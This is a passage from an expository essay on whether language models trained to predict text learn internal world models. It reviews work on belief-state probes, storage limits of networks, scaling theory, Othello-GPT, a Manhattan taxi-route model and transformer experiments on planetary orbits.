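Results from artificial strings may not carry over to prose, where many hidden variables affect the text at once. In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) added a known variable to text that looks fairly ordinary. Google's Gemma 2 2B model wrote 400,000 short documents while Jerpelea nudged its internal activity in one of eight directions at every token. The directions were arranged in a ring, and the active one lasted about 20 tokens on average before switching to one of its two neighbors. Jerpelea then trained a new 110-million-parameter model on the documents alone.

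A probe recovered the correct beliefs about the active direction from this model with an R² of 0.49. The probe's best guess was right 57.7% of the time, compared with 76.2% for an ideal observer with full knowledge of Gemma and the ring. But a control model reached an R² of 0.41 on the same documents, even though the directions in its training text switched at random to any of the other seven. So most of the score came from recognizing how each direction affects the wording, and only 0.08 seems to reflect the ring. Before the first switch in a document, when knowledge of the ring can't help, the two models did equally well. That supports Jerpelea's interpretation, although the advantage is small and comes from a single experiment.

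Full-sized language models can also pick up a hidden process from their prompt, without further training. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested six open models from Alibaba, Meta and Google on sequences of 20,000 letters generated by 40 hidden Markov models. They designed 30 of these processes themselves, so the language models are unlikely to have encountered those in training. Late in each sequence, probes recovered the correct beliefs with peak R² values between 0.83 and 0.99.

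The researchers also tested whether the models used this information. At the last ten letters, they replaced the part of the activity that carried the belief with the corresponding part for a different sequence. In the last third of the layers, this swap moved the model's prediction towards the one that fitted the new belief. Inserting a random belief had no such effect. The swap resembles overwriting the position of the glass, which is the test the middle reading requires.

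The evidence isn't conclusive, however. A belief state includes the information needed for the next prediction, and the intervention may have worked by changing only that part. Balcells and colleagues could also alter the rest of the belief and trace the change through later layers, but whether it affects later predictions is unresolved. They had also chosen processes that the models predicted well. Even so, the predictions were less accurate than the probe results would lead one to expect. Qwen3.5-9B, the model they describe in most detail, was typically about as accurate as a predictor that knows the process but sees only the last three to five letters.

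### What optimality leaves undecided

The theory determines which texts a perfect predictor must treat differently, but not how it does so. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that stores every sensible conversation up to a certain length and chooses each reply by looking it up. Its conversation would be as good as a person's, but Block argued that it would have no intelligence of its own, because intelligence depends on how a system produces its answers.

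A perfect predictor could be a table that lists the right probabilities for every possible text, with one row per text. For the Zero-One-Random process, the table needs 32 rows to cover pasts of ten tokens and about 34 billion to cover pasts of 100 tokens. The process's three causal states give exactly the same predictions.

The table also satisfies the theorem about causal states, because each row belongs to a single causal state, so the row identifies the state. That is enough for the weak reading. The middle reading fails, even though the predictions are perfect, because no part of the table represents the state of the process, and rows that belong to the same causal state share only the numbers in them. The definition of optimality sets no limit on size, so it allows such a table for English even though the table would be far too large to store.

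Transformers that predict optimally can still differ in their internal design. Rick Goldstein set a transformer's weights by hand so that it solved RRXOR perfectly. Shai and colleagues (2024) note that a linear probe would not find the belief states in this network. The linear patterns they found in their own networks are therefore a result of training and could not have been deduced from optimality alone.

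The update rule processes tokens one at a time, but trained transformers reach the correct beliefs while processing them in parallel. *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) examines how a one-layer transformer does this on Mess3. Its attention component, which collects information from earlier tokens, starts from the belief appropriate to an empty context. It then adds a correction for each token, calculated as if the others weren't there. In one of the paper's examples, moving a token one place further back shrinks its correction to 55% of its previous size.

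The sum of these corrections only approximates the true belief, and plotting it gives a fractal of the wrong shape. The next component of the network converts the sum into something close to the true belief. To predict these details, the researchers had to combine the theory of optimal prediction with the constraints that attention imposes.

For natural language, however, Shai and colleagues expect a full belief state to need more dimensions than a transformer's activations have, so a real model could store only a compressed version. Their theory of perfect prediction does not determine which distinctions the compression would preserve. A model could keep those that matter for grammar and style and lose many that concern physical events, such as a glass falling.

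The theory also gives physical facts no special status, because the hidden states are those of whatever produces the text, including the writer. When someone writes about a bottle of water left in a freezer, the hidden state covers whether the water froze, whether the writer prefers "cracked" to "burst", how annoyed they are and whether they are making the story up. A perfect predictor must track each of these to the extent that it affects the wording.

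A predictor trained on many writers has to work out who is writing as well as what state that person is in. The variable Jerpelea planted was a condition of the writer, Gemma, and not a fact about anything in the documents.

Now suppose the owner of the bottle hears a crack from the freezer and complains online without opening the door. The complaint may be identical whether the bottle or the ice tray broke. Unless the difference affects something the owner writes later, both situations belong to the same causal state, and a perfect predictor doesn't need to distinguish them.

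## What a model of limited size has reason to learn

A table of the right probabilities for every possible text would be too large to build. OLMo 2 1B has a vocabulary of 100,278 tokens, which allows about 10⁵⁰ different texts of just ten tokens, roughly as many as there are atoms in the Earth.

A model can't store all its training text. Qwen3 8B has about 8 billion parameters, which take up 128 billion bits at the usual 16 bits each. Suppose its 36 trillion training tokens were all English web pages, compressed to the estimated minimum of 0.593 bits per byte. They would take up about 100 trillion bits, or about 800 times as much as the parameters can hold.

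The best defence of premise 4, the claim that good prediction takes internal states that represent facts or mechanisms, rests on this shortage of space. When storage is limited, each stored item has to help predict many texts, and a general rule helps with more texts than a single table entry does. Some set of associations may give the same probabilities as a model of the bottle, the water and the ice, but if the associations take up more room, they won't fit in a small enough language model.

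Most of those 100 trillion bits are accidents of wording that a model does not need to keep. In 2023 the writer Ted Chiang compared ChatGPT to a blurry JPEG of the web, a copy that saves space by losing detail. Computational Complexity's *Blurry JPEG or Frozen Concentrate* (2023) replied that orange juice concentrate is a better comparison. On this view, everything people have written is one random sample of what they could have written. Training removes the randomness, as a factory removes water from juice, and generating text adds new randomness. The model then needs room only for the regularities, of which there are also a great many.

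### Addition and the table of sums

Arithmetic is the clearest case of learning a rule instead of memorizing a table of answers. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) give the example of predicting what follows "2534 + 7261 =" and point out that memorizing the answers becomes very inefficient for large enough numbers.

There are 81 million sums of two four-digit numbers, and each answer takes about 14 bits, so a complete table would need more than a billion bits. The method taught in school needs only the sums of single digits and a rule for carrying, which would fit into a few thousand bits. Adding a digit to both numbers gives the table 100 times as many entries but doesn't change the method. The method also gives the right answer to sums that never appeared in training, as the strong reading of "models the world" requires.

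Few physical regularities help a model predict text as reliably as the rules of addition do. Addition has no exceptions, and the text before the equals sign contains everything needed to find the answer. A story about a bottle in a freezer seldom mentions how full the bottle was or how thick the glass was, so even the correct physical law gives only a probability that it will break.

### A storage budget

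The minimum description length principle is the standard form of the trade-off between rules and entries in information theory. Under this principle, the best model of some data has the lowest sum of its own length in bits and its total loss on the data. The same sum limits the loss of Solomonoff's predictor. Anything added to the model has to lower the loss by more than it increases the model's length.

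Suppose that storing a fact takes 50 bits and then saves three bits each time a writer mentions it. (These numbers and the others in this budget are invented.) Sixteen mentions save 48 bits and 17 save 51, so the fact is worth storing if the text mentions it at least 17 times.

Now suppose the facts are about things that break when they freeze, such as beer bottles, jars of soup, water pipes and car radiators. Suppose also that a law about water expanding as it freezes, and whatever is needed to apply it, takes 2,000 bits. If the law replaces entries of 50 bits each, it takes the same space as 40 entries and saves 50 bits for every further case. With 100 cases, it saves 3,000 bits.

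A law can be worth storing even when none of the facts it covers are. Suppose the text mentions each of 200 kinds of container five times. Storing a fact about any one kind would take 50 bits and save 15, so a model that stored only facts should store none of these. Storing the law would take 2,000 bits and save 3,000 across the thousand mentions. The law would also apply to another kind of container that no one has written about. If training made the same tradeoff, it would favor the strong reading wherever many scattered texts depended on one mechanism.

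### What networks have room for

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) measured how much factual knowledge a network can hold. They invented up to 20 million people, each with a randomly chosen birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and gender, and trained networks from scratch on short biographies of them. Each person's details amount to 47.6 bits. The researchers then used the loss on only the names and details to calculate how many bits a network must have stored to predict them that well.

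When each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, networks of very different sizes and shapes could store about two bits per parameter, and none exceeded 2.3. Storing the facts about one person therefore takes about 24 parameters. At two bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters could store 14 billion bits, which Allen-Zhu and Li estimate is more than the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks combined.

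The two-bit figure may be somewhat low. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) cites a 2025 estimate by Morris and colleagues of about 3.6 bits per parameter. According to Li, Morris and colleagues also found that models memorize until their capacity is full and only then begin to generalize. The defence of premise 4 predicts this, since a model with spare capacity can memorize text without learning a rule. The finding also means that the pressure to learn rules depends on the amount of text relative to the size of the model.

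The biographies could reveal little about rules, because their details were random. The one exception was the city where each person worked, which followed from their employer. With 263 employers, a network could learn at most 263 pairings of employer and city, then derive the city for millions of people. Allen-Zhu and Li therefore did not count the city as additional knowledge.

Li's own study gives some evidence that the size of a real model limits its knowledge of facts more strictly than its skills. He wrote 1,400 questions whose answers can't be worked out from anything else, such as the year an obscure museum opened, and used most of them to test models from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. Accuracy rose steadily with the logarithm of size (R² = 0.91). Among models of the same size, newer ones were no better than older ones, within measurement error. For reasoning benchmarks,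 by contrast, he cites a finding that the size needed for a given score halves about every three and a half months. Li concludes that developers keep finding ways to fit reasoning into fewer parameters but can't do this with arbitrary facts.

The contrast fits a limited storage budget, because a model can find a more compact form for a skill but not for a random date. The correlation with size is probably overstated, though, because Li dropped questions that a weaker reference model answered correctly and a stronger one didn't. Better reasoning scores may also come from training that follows the prediction stage. The result concerns reasoning in general, not physics, so it doesn't show that the models hold compact physical laws.

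### How training departs from the budget

Training doesn't minimize description length exactly. The number of parameters is fixed in advance, and the loss is the same whether a model gets its predictions from ten parameters or ten million. Many developers add a mild penalty on large parameter values, but the penalty is only loosely related to the number of bits needed to describe the model. Training also proceeds by small adjustments that each lower the loss a little. If no series of these adjustments leads to a compact rule, training won't find it, even if the rule would lower the loss a great deal.

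In practice, networks can fall far short of the ideal budget, in which a 50-bit fact is worth storing after 17 mentions. Allen-Zhu and Li's networks needed about 1,000 exposures to each fact to store two bits per parameter, and with 100 exposures they stored only about one.

Capacity was also slightly lower when the networks processed a single biography of each person 1,000 times than when the wording and order kept changing. This was apparently because they used some of their capacity to memorize sentence structures.

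Earlier work by the same researchers found that varying the biographies made a much larger difference to what the networks could do with the facts. A network trained on one biography per person could complete a sentence such as "Anya Briar Forger was born on". But after further training to answer questions about half the people, it could answer almost none about the other half. A network trained on varied biographies could answer them. Both networks had stored the birthdays, but only the second had stored them in a form it could use for a new purpose. A low loss on familiar sentences therefore doesn't guarantee a usable representation of the facts, even in a model of limited size.

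### Common skills first

If useful knowledge competes for limited room, the most frequently useful knowledge should win. Michaud and colleagues built a theory on this idea. They suppose that what a model learns comes in separate pieces, which they call quanta, such as a fact or the ability to continue a numbered list. Ranked from most to least used, the k-th piece helps with a randomly chosen token with a probability proportional to

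k^−(α+1)

where α is a positive number that sets how quickly usefulness falls off. If training adds the pieces in that order, a model with the first n of them has an avoidable loss proportional to n^−α. This would explain why loss falls smoothly as models grow, even if each skill arrives suddenly.

They tested the theory on an artificial problem with 500 subtasks. In each subtask, the network had to work out whether the number of 1s at three particular places in a string of bits was odd or even. The most common subtask came up about 6,000 times as often as the rarest. Networks that were larger or trained for longer solved more subtasks, roughly from the most common to the rarest, and each subtask went from unsolved to solved quite abruptly.

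Michaud and colleagues found weaker evidence in real language. They studied Pythia, a family of open models, and used the smallest to group 10,000 tokens by which parameters training would adjust to improve each prediction. Many groups corresponded to a recognizable skill. The groups' sizes fell off with a slope of about −1.24. The researchers expected −1.08 from the theory, but they put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more. Predictions of most tokens improved at several model sizes instead of one, so if the theory is right, most tokens depend on several pieces of knowledge. The researchers say their riskiest assumption was that everything a model learns comes in separate pieces.

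Later research suggests a more complicated order of learning. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) finds that the theory usually underestimates how fast loss falls with further training, and proposes a "Domino" model that fits published results somewhat better. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) lists several accounts in which the order also depends on how skills build on one another. In one, broad training supplies the prerequisites for a narrow skill. In another, language models learn the parts of a task before the whole.

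This matters for a model of limited size because the number of bits a law adds depends on what the model already has. The 2,000 bits for the law about freezing might include 1,500 for handling containers, liquids and temperature. If the model already needs those for recipes and weather reports, the law adds only 500 bits and saves that many after ten cases. Judging a law by frequency alone would therefore underestimate the value of learning one that combines familiar parts. Addition and multiplication, for example, are useful in so many texts that a physics formula may add little more than instructions for combining them.

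### Rare facts and laws

The same considerations give a model reason to leave some facts out. A fact that the training text mentions ten times takes 50 bits to store and saves only 30. Li describes the result as a frequency cutoff for each model, which stores facts above the cutoff and lacks those below it. In his tests on computer scientists whose work had been cited only 10 to 50 times, even a model with 1.6 trillion parameters couldn't reliably name a scientist's field and one real publication, system or colleague.

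Allen-Zhu and Li tested the extreme case by mixing their biographies with others drawn from a pool of 100 million people. The additional biographies made up seven-eighths of the training text, but the pool was so large that most of its members never appeared and few appeared more than once. The networks learned almost nothing about them, yet the additional text cut their capacity to store facts about the people who appeared 100 times by a factor of 20. When the additional text instead repeated the same thousand people, it did not reduce that capacity.

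A law's usefulness is harder to judge because the training text is so long. A 2,000-bit law that saves three bits per use saves more bits than it takes up after 667 uses. In 36 trillion tokens, that is one use in every 54 billion tokens, and almost any physical regularity that people write about would be used at least that often.

The size of the model sets a much stricter limit. At two bits per parameter, 8 billion parameters hold 16 billion bits, or 320 million facts of 50 bits each. Once the parameters are full, a new 2,000-bit law has to displace 40 facts. If the least useful stored facts each appear 1,000 times in the training text and save three bits each time, those 40 save 120,000 bits in total. To be worth storing, the law has to improve the prediction of more than 40,000 tokens by three bits each.

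Laws about things falling, breaking and freezing should pass that test easily, since 40,000 tokens is only one in 900 million. A law that affects a word only when someone reports an unusual experiment might not pass. Its importance in physics makes no difference, because the loss gives every token the same weight. In a comment on the essay containing Yudkowsky's argument about factoring and hashes, Ward A illustrated this with a sentence that begins "It was a rainy day in Nairobi, the capital of". People care whether a program can supply the country, but predicting "capital" after "the" counts just as much toward the loss.

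### Limited computation

Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, concluded from those examples that GPT models are trained on a task harder than being a human. The AI researcher Jan Kulveit replied the next day, agreeing that predicting internet text doesn't limit a program to human ability but objecting to the comparison. He argued that a brain also predicts its sensory input, and that with unlimited resources this task would be just as difficult, since it would include predicting the results of every physics experiment a person might watch.

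According to Kulveit, people and GPT models differ in what they predict, how they are built and how limited they are, but both face the problem of "how to allocate limited computational resources to minimise prediction error". A system with limited resources probably wouldn't devote much of them to predicting a list of random numbers, even though a perfect predictor would reverse whatever process generated it. We therefore learn little about what a model will do from what the loss would reward in principle. Kulveit compared this to people trying to predict winning lottery numbers, where the large reward for success tells us little about the people.

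Yudkowsky answered that he hadn't been comparing GPT's task with everything a brain might be trying to do. According to a later reviewer in the discussion of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, he claimed that being an actual human is not enough to solve GPT's task. Another commenter defended the essay by arguing that improving beyond human ability keeps lowering the loss, whether or not any model reaches the minimum.

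Kulveit's objection has more force against Premise 4, which is about what a predictor contains. Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, made a similar point with a game of rock paper scissors in which a player sees the opponent's move in advance, but in encrypted form. Perfect play requires breaking the code, but a program that wins a third of its games is only guessing, so we can't learn anything about it from the difficulty of perfect play.

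Kulveit's point also shows that the storage budget leaves out computation. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it can take only a limited number of successive steps before each prediction. Some rules take little space to store but many steps to apply. Factoring a number by trying every possible divisor takes only a few lines of instructions, but it is far too slow for very large numbers. Simulating a glass bouncing down a staircase might also take more steps than a model has layers. A larger set of associations that gives a rough answer at once could then be a better use of the model's resources.

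Writing out intermediate steps gives a model more computation, but it may also let the model reproduce useful steps that people have written down. In comments under Yudkowsky's essay, Christiano contrasted asking a model to predict the outcome of a news story with asking it to predict what a person would write while reasoning about the outcome. If the second method works better, some of the model's ability comes from reproducing those steps. A model might calculate where a glass lands by following a textbook solution line by line, but do no such calculation when it predicts the next word of a story.

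A rule that is both short and quick to apply may still not be the correct law. A model could store the rule of thumb that liquid left in a freezer breaks its container, which might take perhaps 300 bits. The law that water expands when it freezes would take 1,700 bits more, enough space for 34 facts. If each of those facts appears 1,000 times and saves three bits each time, the law has to save three bits over the rule of thumb on more than 34,000 tokens to be the better use of the space. Those tokens would have to come from stories about vodka, half-empty bottles and flexible plastic, because in most stories about freezers the two give nearly the same prediction. A model of limited size therefore has reason to learn whichever rule most improves its predictions of the wording for the space it takes. Researchers have used simulated planetary orbits to test whether a network that predicts well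 has found the law or only a substitute for it.

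## Tests in small artificial worlds

A network that predicts stories about freezers might keep track of whether the water has frozen, or it might rely on words that tend to occur together. Researchers cannot easily tell which from English text, because they cannot list the true state of everything a web page describes and compare it with the network's internal activity. In a board game or a simulated solar system, a short program can calculate the true state at every step. Researchers also know all the rules, so they can test the network on questions whose answers were not in its training data.

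The belief-state experiments had the same advantage, but their strings of symbols weren't about anything. Discs, street corners and planets have positions, and known rules govern what can happen next. Experiments with them test premise 4 more directly, because researchers can check separately whether a network represents where things are and whether it has learned the rules.

### A board inside Othello-GPT

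In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a 64-square board. Every move must trap at least one opposing disc in a line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change color. Whether a move is legal therefore depends on the current colors of the discs, which may have changed several times during the game.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million Othello games of random legal moves. Each game was a list of squares, such as C4 or E3, with each square represented by an arbitrary token. Nothing in the input indicated that the squares form a grid or that the discs have colors. After training, the network's top prediction for the next move in a new game was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training.

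Memorized games can't explain this result. The researchers trained another copy without any game that opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves, and its error rate was still only 0.02%.

They then used probes to test whether the state of the board could be read from the network's activity. Linear probes, which can only take weighted sums, got the contents of a square wrong more than 20% of the time, only slightly better than on an untrained network. Probes with one additional layer had an error rate as low as 1.7%, compared with over 25% on an untrained network, so the probes alone couldn't explain the low error rate.

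To test whether the network used this board, Li and colleagues changed one disc on it, for example from white to black. They adjusted the network's activity in small steps until the probe's output changed to the new color, and repeated this at each later layer so that unedited information couldn't undo the change. The network's predictions shifted toward the moves that would be legal on the edited board, which is the kind of evidence the middle reading requires.

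The linear probes had done poorly because of how the researchers labeled the discs. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the network represents discs as "mine" or "yours" from the point of view of the player about to move, which makes the rule for trapping discs the same on every turn. They could change the network's moves with simple vector arithmetic on its activity. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu, 2023) reports that linear probes using the "mine" and "yours" labels were right 90.8% of the time after the first layer and 99.5% in the last three. A network can therefore contain an orderly model of its world that researchers miss because they expected different categories.

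However, Othello is an unusually favorable case. The list of moves determines the whole board, and almost any disc can soon affect which moves are legal, so a network that loses track of a disc will make worse predictions within a few moves. Losing track of a glass on the floor in a story may never affect predictions, because the story may not mention the glass again.

### A taxi that loses its place

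The best-known negative result comes from *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), in which Vafa, Chen and colleagues trained transformers on taxi rides in Manhattan. Each ride consisted of a starting point, a destination and a series of turns, such as north or southwest. The most accurate model was trained on random routes, and 99% of its turns were legal. But the map that the researchers reconstructed from the routes it generated had streets with impossible orientations and flyovers crossing other roads.

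The researchers also tested whether the model treated two routes alike when both ended at the same corner and had the same destination. Such routes come close to meeting the definition of a shared causal state, because the same continuations are possible after both. The model scored 100% when the test covered only the next turn, but 50% when it covered longer continuations. The model's routes also got much worse when the researchers forced the taxi away from its destination on three-quarters of its turns. They concluded that the model was very far from having recovered the street map.

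Two years later, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, looked inside the model trained on random routes and found a good map. They could decode 99.6% of the intersections from its activity with at least 90% accuracy. When they overwrote the taxi's encoded position with an intersection next to the destination, the model made the right final turn in at least one case for 99.3% of the intersections they could test. When they inserted an intersection and a legal turn, the representation of the correct next intersection grew the most for 76.6% of streets and was among the five that grew most for 93.3%.

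Beckmann and colleagues traced the bad routes to errors about where the taxi was. The model represents 4,516 corners mostly within 244 dimensions, so their representations overlap. If the signal for the taxi's true position weakens, the signal for another corner can exceed it, and the model may choose a turn that is legal only at that other corner. The correct signal was especially weak when the taxi had made at least 60 moves and was still at least 20 moves from its destination. Such situations made up 0.1% of the training data but 5.4% of the test. Strengthening the correct signal or removing the interference from other corners made illegal moves much less likely.

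The longer continuations had misled the earlier researchers in a similar way. In all 146 pairs of routes that Beckmann and colleagues inspected, including 94 that had failed the test, the model's activity correctly indicated the taxi's location, the shared corner, at the end of both routes. The model's errors came later, during the difficult continuation.

So the middle reading probably holds for the taxi model, despite its behavior. This helps defenders of premise 4, but it also shows that predictions reveal little about what produces them. Neither a nearly perfect record of legal turns nor an absurd set of routes is enough to establish whether a model has a map.

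### Predicting orbits without the law of gravity

Street maps have no laws of nature, so they can't tell us much about the strong reading. Planetary motion is a better test because its history provides two successful accounts of the same observations. In the early 17th century, Johannes Kepler found that each planet follows an ellipse with the sun at one focus. This predicted planetary positions very precisely but didn't explain why the orbits had that shape. Isaac Newton later derived the ellipses from a law of gravity:

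F = G m₁m₂ / r²

Here F is the force between two bodies, m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Newton's law also applies to tides and falling apples, which Kepler's ellipses don't cover.

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a transformer that predicts orbits would progress from Kepler's laws to Newton's, as physics did. They simulated ten million solar systems with one to ten planets each, ignoring the planets' slight pull on one another. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, so that every position became a pair of tokens, and trained a 109-million-parameter transformer on the resulting 20 billion tokens.

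The model predicted positions in new solar systems with an R² above 0.9999. Its squared error when predicting one step ahead was about 1/6,000 of the error from assuming the planets don't move.

The researchers then trained the network further to output the force on a planet instead of its next position. For the planets of our solar system, they gave it the true force at 1% of the points. Newton's law would make the remaining forces easy to calculate, because the force on a planet always points toward the sun and its strength varies only with the inverse square of the planet's distance from the sun. The network still predicted the forces poorly.

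In a larger test, they used 10,000 simulated systems and asked only for the strength of the force. A planet's path around a much heavier sun doesn't depend on the planet's own mass, so no network could work out this force from positions alone. The researchers therefore included the true force at two points of each test orbit in the training data, so the network only had to work out the effect of distance.

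They then used symbolic regression, an automated search for a formula, to describe the network's answers. On five samples of solar systems it returned five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't include distance. As a control, the researchers replaced the network with a simple method that had the true masses, positions and velocities. The same search recovered Newton's law from all five samples.

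These strange formulas are best understood as evidence that the network applied no consistent law. Symbolic regression always returns some formula, and if the network's answers are merely inaccurate, it can easily return a different one for each sample. The control shows that the search works, but the control's task was easier than the network's, because the network had to infer everything from positions.

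Vafa and colleagues also gave a smaller version of the problem to three 2025 chatbots (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro). Each received a planet's path and the numbers for ten points on it, and had to predict the numbers for the other points without being told that they were forces. Most of the results were poor. Newton's law was almost certainly in the chatbots' training data, since it appears in so many textbooks, but evidently that doesn't ensure that they will apply it when a problem doesn't mention it.

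### How a network extrapolates

Force might have been an unlucky choice of task, so Vafa and colleagues devised a more general test, the inductive bias probe. It examines a network's predictions, whereas the probes used on Othello-GPT read the network's activity. Many rules can fit a small set of examples, so a network's predictions for other cases reveal its inductive bias, meaning the rules it tends to follow. If the network has learned the states of a world, its extrapolations should depend on them.

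One of their worlds is a line of five positions. A walker starts at position 1 and can step right, step left or stay. "Right, right, left" and "right, stay" are different sequences, but both end at position 2. The test on this world works as follows:

1. Give each position a label, 0 or 1, at random.
2. Train the network further on 100 sequences with the labels of their final positions.
3. Record its predicted labels for other sequences.
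4. Repeat with new random labels, 100 times in all, starting from the original network each time.

The researchers then compare pairs of sequences using two measures. R-IB is how often the network gives the same label to two sequences that end in the same state, and D-IB is how often it gives different labels to two sequences that end in different states. Both are necessary because a network that always gave the label 0 would score perfectly on R-IB and fail on D-IB. They rescale the scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

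On the five positions, the transformer's top prediction for the next move was always legal, but the model scored only 0.48 on R-IB and 0.68 on D-IB. On Othello, where the states are whole boards, it scored 0.70 on R-IB and 0.62 on D-IB. The same kind of network without any training on games scored 0.71 and 0.84, so learning to predict moves had made it worse at telling boards apart.

This is surprising, given how accurately other researchers had read the board from Othello-GPT. Part of the explanation is that different boards can have the same legal moves. The transformer's D-IB was 0.46 for such boards and 0.63 for boards with different legal moves, so it tended to group boards by which moves could come next, and next-token training directly rewards that grouping. Beckmann and colleagues found a similar pattern in the taxi model, where corners with the same legal turns had similar representations.

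But the network still had information about the board. When Vafa and colleagues trained it to predict which player had more discs, it was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for a network that had never trained on games. The inductive bias probe's scores also depend on the details of the test. With 500 examples instead of 100, the transformer's D-IB on Othello rose to 0.85 while its R-IB fell to 0.58. The probe therefore shows which distinctions a network readily generalizes from, which can differ from the information it has stored.

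An orbit's state consists of continuous quantities such as relative position and velocity, so the researchers used a version of the test that compares how similar the predictions are. The network often made similar predictions for orbits in very different states and different predictions for orbits in nearly the same state. Although it forecast positions very well, it hadn't learned a general tendency to extrapolate in terms of the quantities in Newton's mechanics.

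### Ellipses or forces

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Kepler to Newton* that the experiment's design prevented the network from finding the law. They first consider the bins. An untrained transformer represents bins 3,500 and 3,501 as no more alike than bins 1 and 7,000, so it has to learn from data which bins are neighbors.

Liu and colleagues could recover the true coordinates from the original network's token representations only roughly, with an R² of about 0.86. A circular orbit came out as a fuzzy cloud of points, which makes it much harder to find a law that depends on distance. In their experiments with simple waves, the fitted curve implies that doubling the number of bins requires about 2.2 times as much data for an equally good map.

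They avoided the problem by giving the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers and training it to minimize the squared error in its prediction of the next position. But small errors accumulate when a network makes a long forecast from its own predictions, and some planets in this network's forecasts fell into the sun or flew off into space. Adding random noise to the earlier positions during training made the network robust to such errors, and it then outperformed the best networks that used bins.

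With these changes, what the network learned depended on how much of the past its input included. The table gives the approximate R² of linear probes for each kind of quantity.

| Earlier positions available | Shape of the ellipse | Gravitational force |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.998 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.999 |

The network given 100 of the planet's positions had found something like Kepler's account. Liu and colleagues limited another network to the latest two positions because two are enough to apply Newton's mechanics. They indicate how fast the planet is moving and in which direction, and gravity determines how that motion changes.

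A simple orbit shows how closely the two methods agree. Suppose a planet is on a circular orbit of radius 1 around a sun at (0, 0), in units where G times the sun's mass is 1. It was at (0.98007, −0.19867), and 0.2 units of time later it is at (1, 0). A Keplerian predictor moves it another 0.2 radians around the circle, to (0.98007, 0.19867). A Newtonian predictor extends the motion in a straight line and adds the pull of gravity:

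next = 2 × now − before − 0.2² × now / r³

This gives (0.97993, 0.19867). If one unit is the distance from the Earth to the sun, the two predictions differ by about a hundredth of a bin's width in the original experiment.

As with the rule of thumb about freezers, training favors whatever predicts well, whether or not it is the mechanism. Accuracy slightly favored the ellipses over the law in this experiment, where networks with longer contexts made better predictions. Liu and colleagues explain that fitting a curve to many points is less sensitive to noise than calculating a force from the latest two.

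The result for Newton is also weaker than the R² of 0.999 suggests. The sun's mass was the same in every orbit, so the network couldn't have learned how force depends on mass. Rearranging the formula above gives the force as a weighted sum of the last two positions and the next one, so a probe could recover it from any network that still held the last two positions and had accurately predicted the next. Liu and colleagues didn't edit the force to see whether the next position changed, or test the network on a planet with two suns. The strong reading requires success on something like the two-sun test.

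### Would a better predictor find the law?

A defender of premise 4 might reply that neither network was optimal, which has some force for the taxi model. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) used ordinary next-token training on the same random routes, but for six passes instead of one because performance hadn't levelled off after the first. 97% of the resulting model's routes were valid, and 85% were valid even when random detours replaced three-quarters of its turns. However, it still scored only 0.65 out of 1 for treating equivalent routes alike.

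For orbits, however, even optimal prediction wouldn't determine whether a model uses Kepler's description or Newton's. Four numbers determine all the future positions of a planet around a known sun. These can be its position and velocity, with two numbers each, or the size, shape and orientation of its ellipse and its place on that ellipse. Given the direction of travel, each set can be calculated from the other, so both describe the same causal state, and a perfect predictor could use either.

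The other possible reply is that more varied data would have forced the network to find the law. Vafa and colleagues tried one variation, ten million systems of two bodies with similar masses, and symbolic regression still produced a nonsensical formula. But two such bodies also move in ellipses around their shared center of mass, so Kepler's account would have worked there too.

A better test would use three or more bodies of similar mass. Their paths aren't ellipses, and no general formula gives them, so calculating the forces would lower the loss substantially. Astronomers found Neptune in roughly this way in 1846, from small departures of Uranus from its expected path. Neither orbit study included data of this kind, so the reply remains untested.

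Othello offers some support for the idea that variety in the training data matters. Vafa, Chen and colleagues replaced some of a network's moves with other legal ones, as they had done with the taxi's turns. A network trained on random games continued almost perfectly, while one trained on championship games failed immediately. Good players avoid most legal moves, so their games cover less of what can happen. But the championship dataset was also much smaller, with roughly 140,000 games compared with 20 million random ones, so variety may not be the only cause.

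More informative data aren't always enough, though. In *Do World Models Learn Global Understanding?*, Detkov and Thomson (2026) built worlds of 1,024 numbered states in which actions lead from one state to another. In one world, "left" always undoes "right", so if right leads from state 1 to state 2, left leads from 2 to 1. The researchers withheld 5% of the transitions, choosing only those that could be worked out from the rule and the remaining data. Networks trained to predict the next state learned all the transitions they saw but did no better than chance on the withheld ones.

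Making the networks and the worlds larger didn't help, and neither did longer training. One reason may be that the networks had enough room to memorize the transitions, and so no need to compress them. The largest world had 8,192 states and two actions, so a complete table of its transitions would take about 213,000 bits. At the two bits per parameter that Allen-Zhu and Li measured, the network could store almost a hundred such tables.

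### Changing the training objective

Yet a network of the same size did find the rule when Detkov and Thomson hid the intermediate state in the same two-step training paths, so that it had to work out the combined effect of two actions. It got 97% of the missing transitions right. The average across several kinds of rule was 96%, although no network learned that repeating an action several times leads back to the start.

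The networks did much worse when they had to infer one missing transition before they could infer another. Accuracy fell from 95% on one-step inferences to 49% on two-step inferences and 15% on three-step inferences. Training on paths of four actions raised two-step accuracy to 95%.

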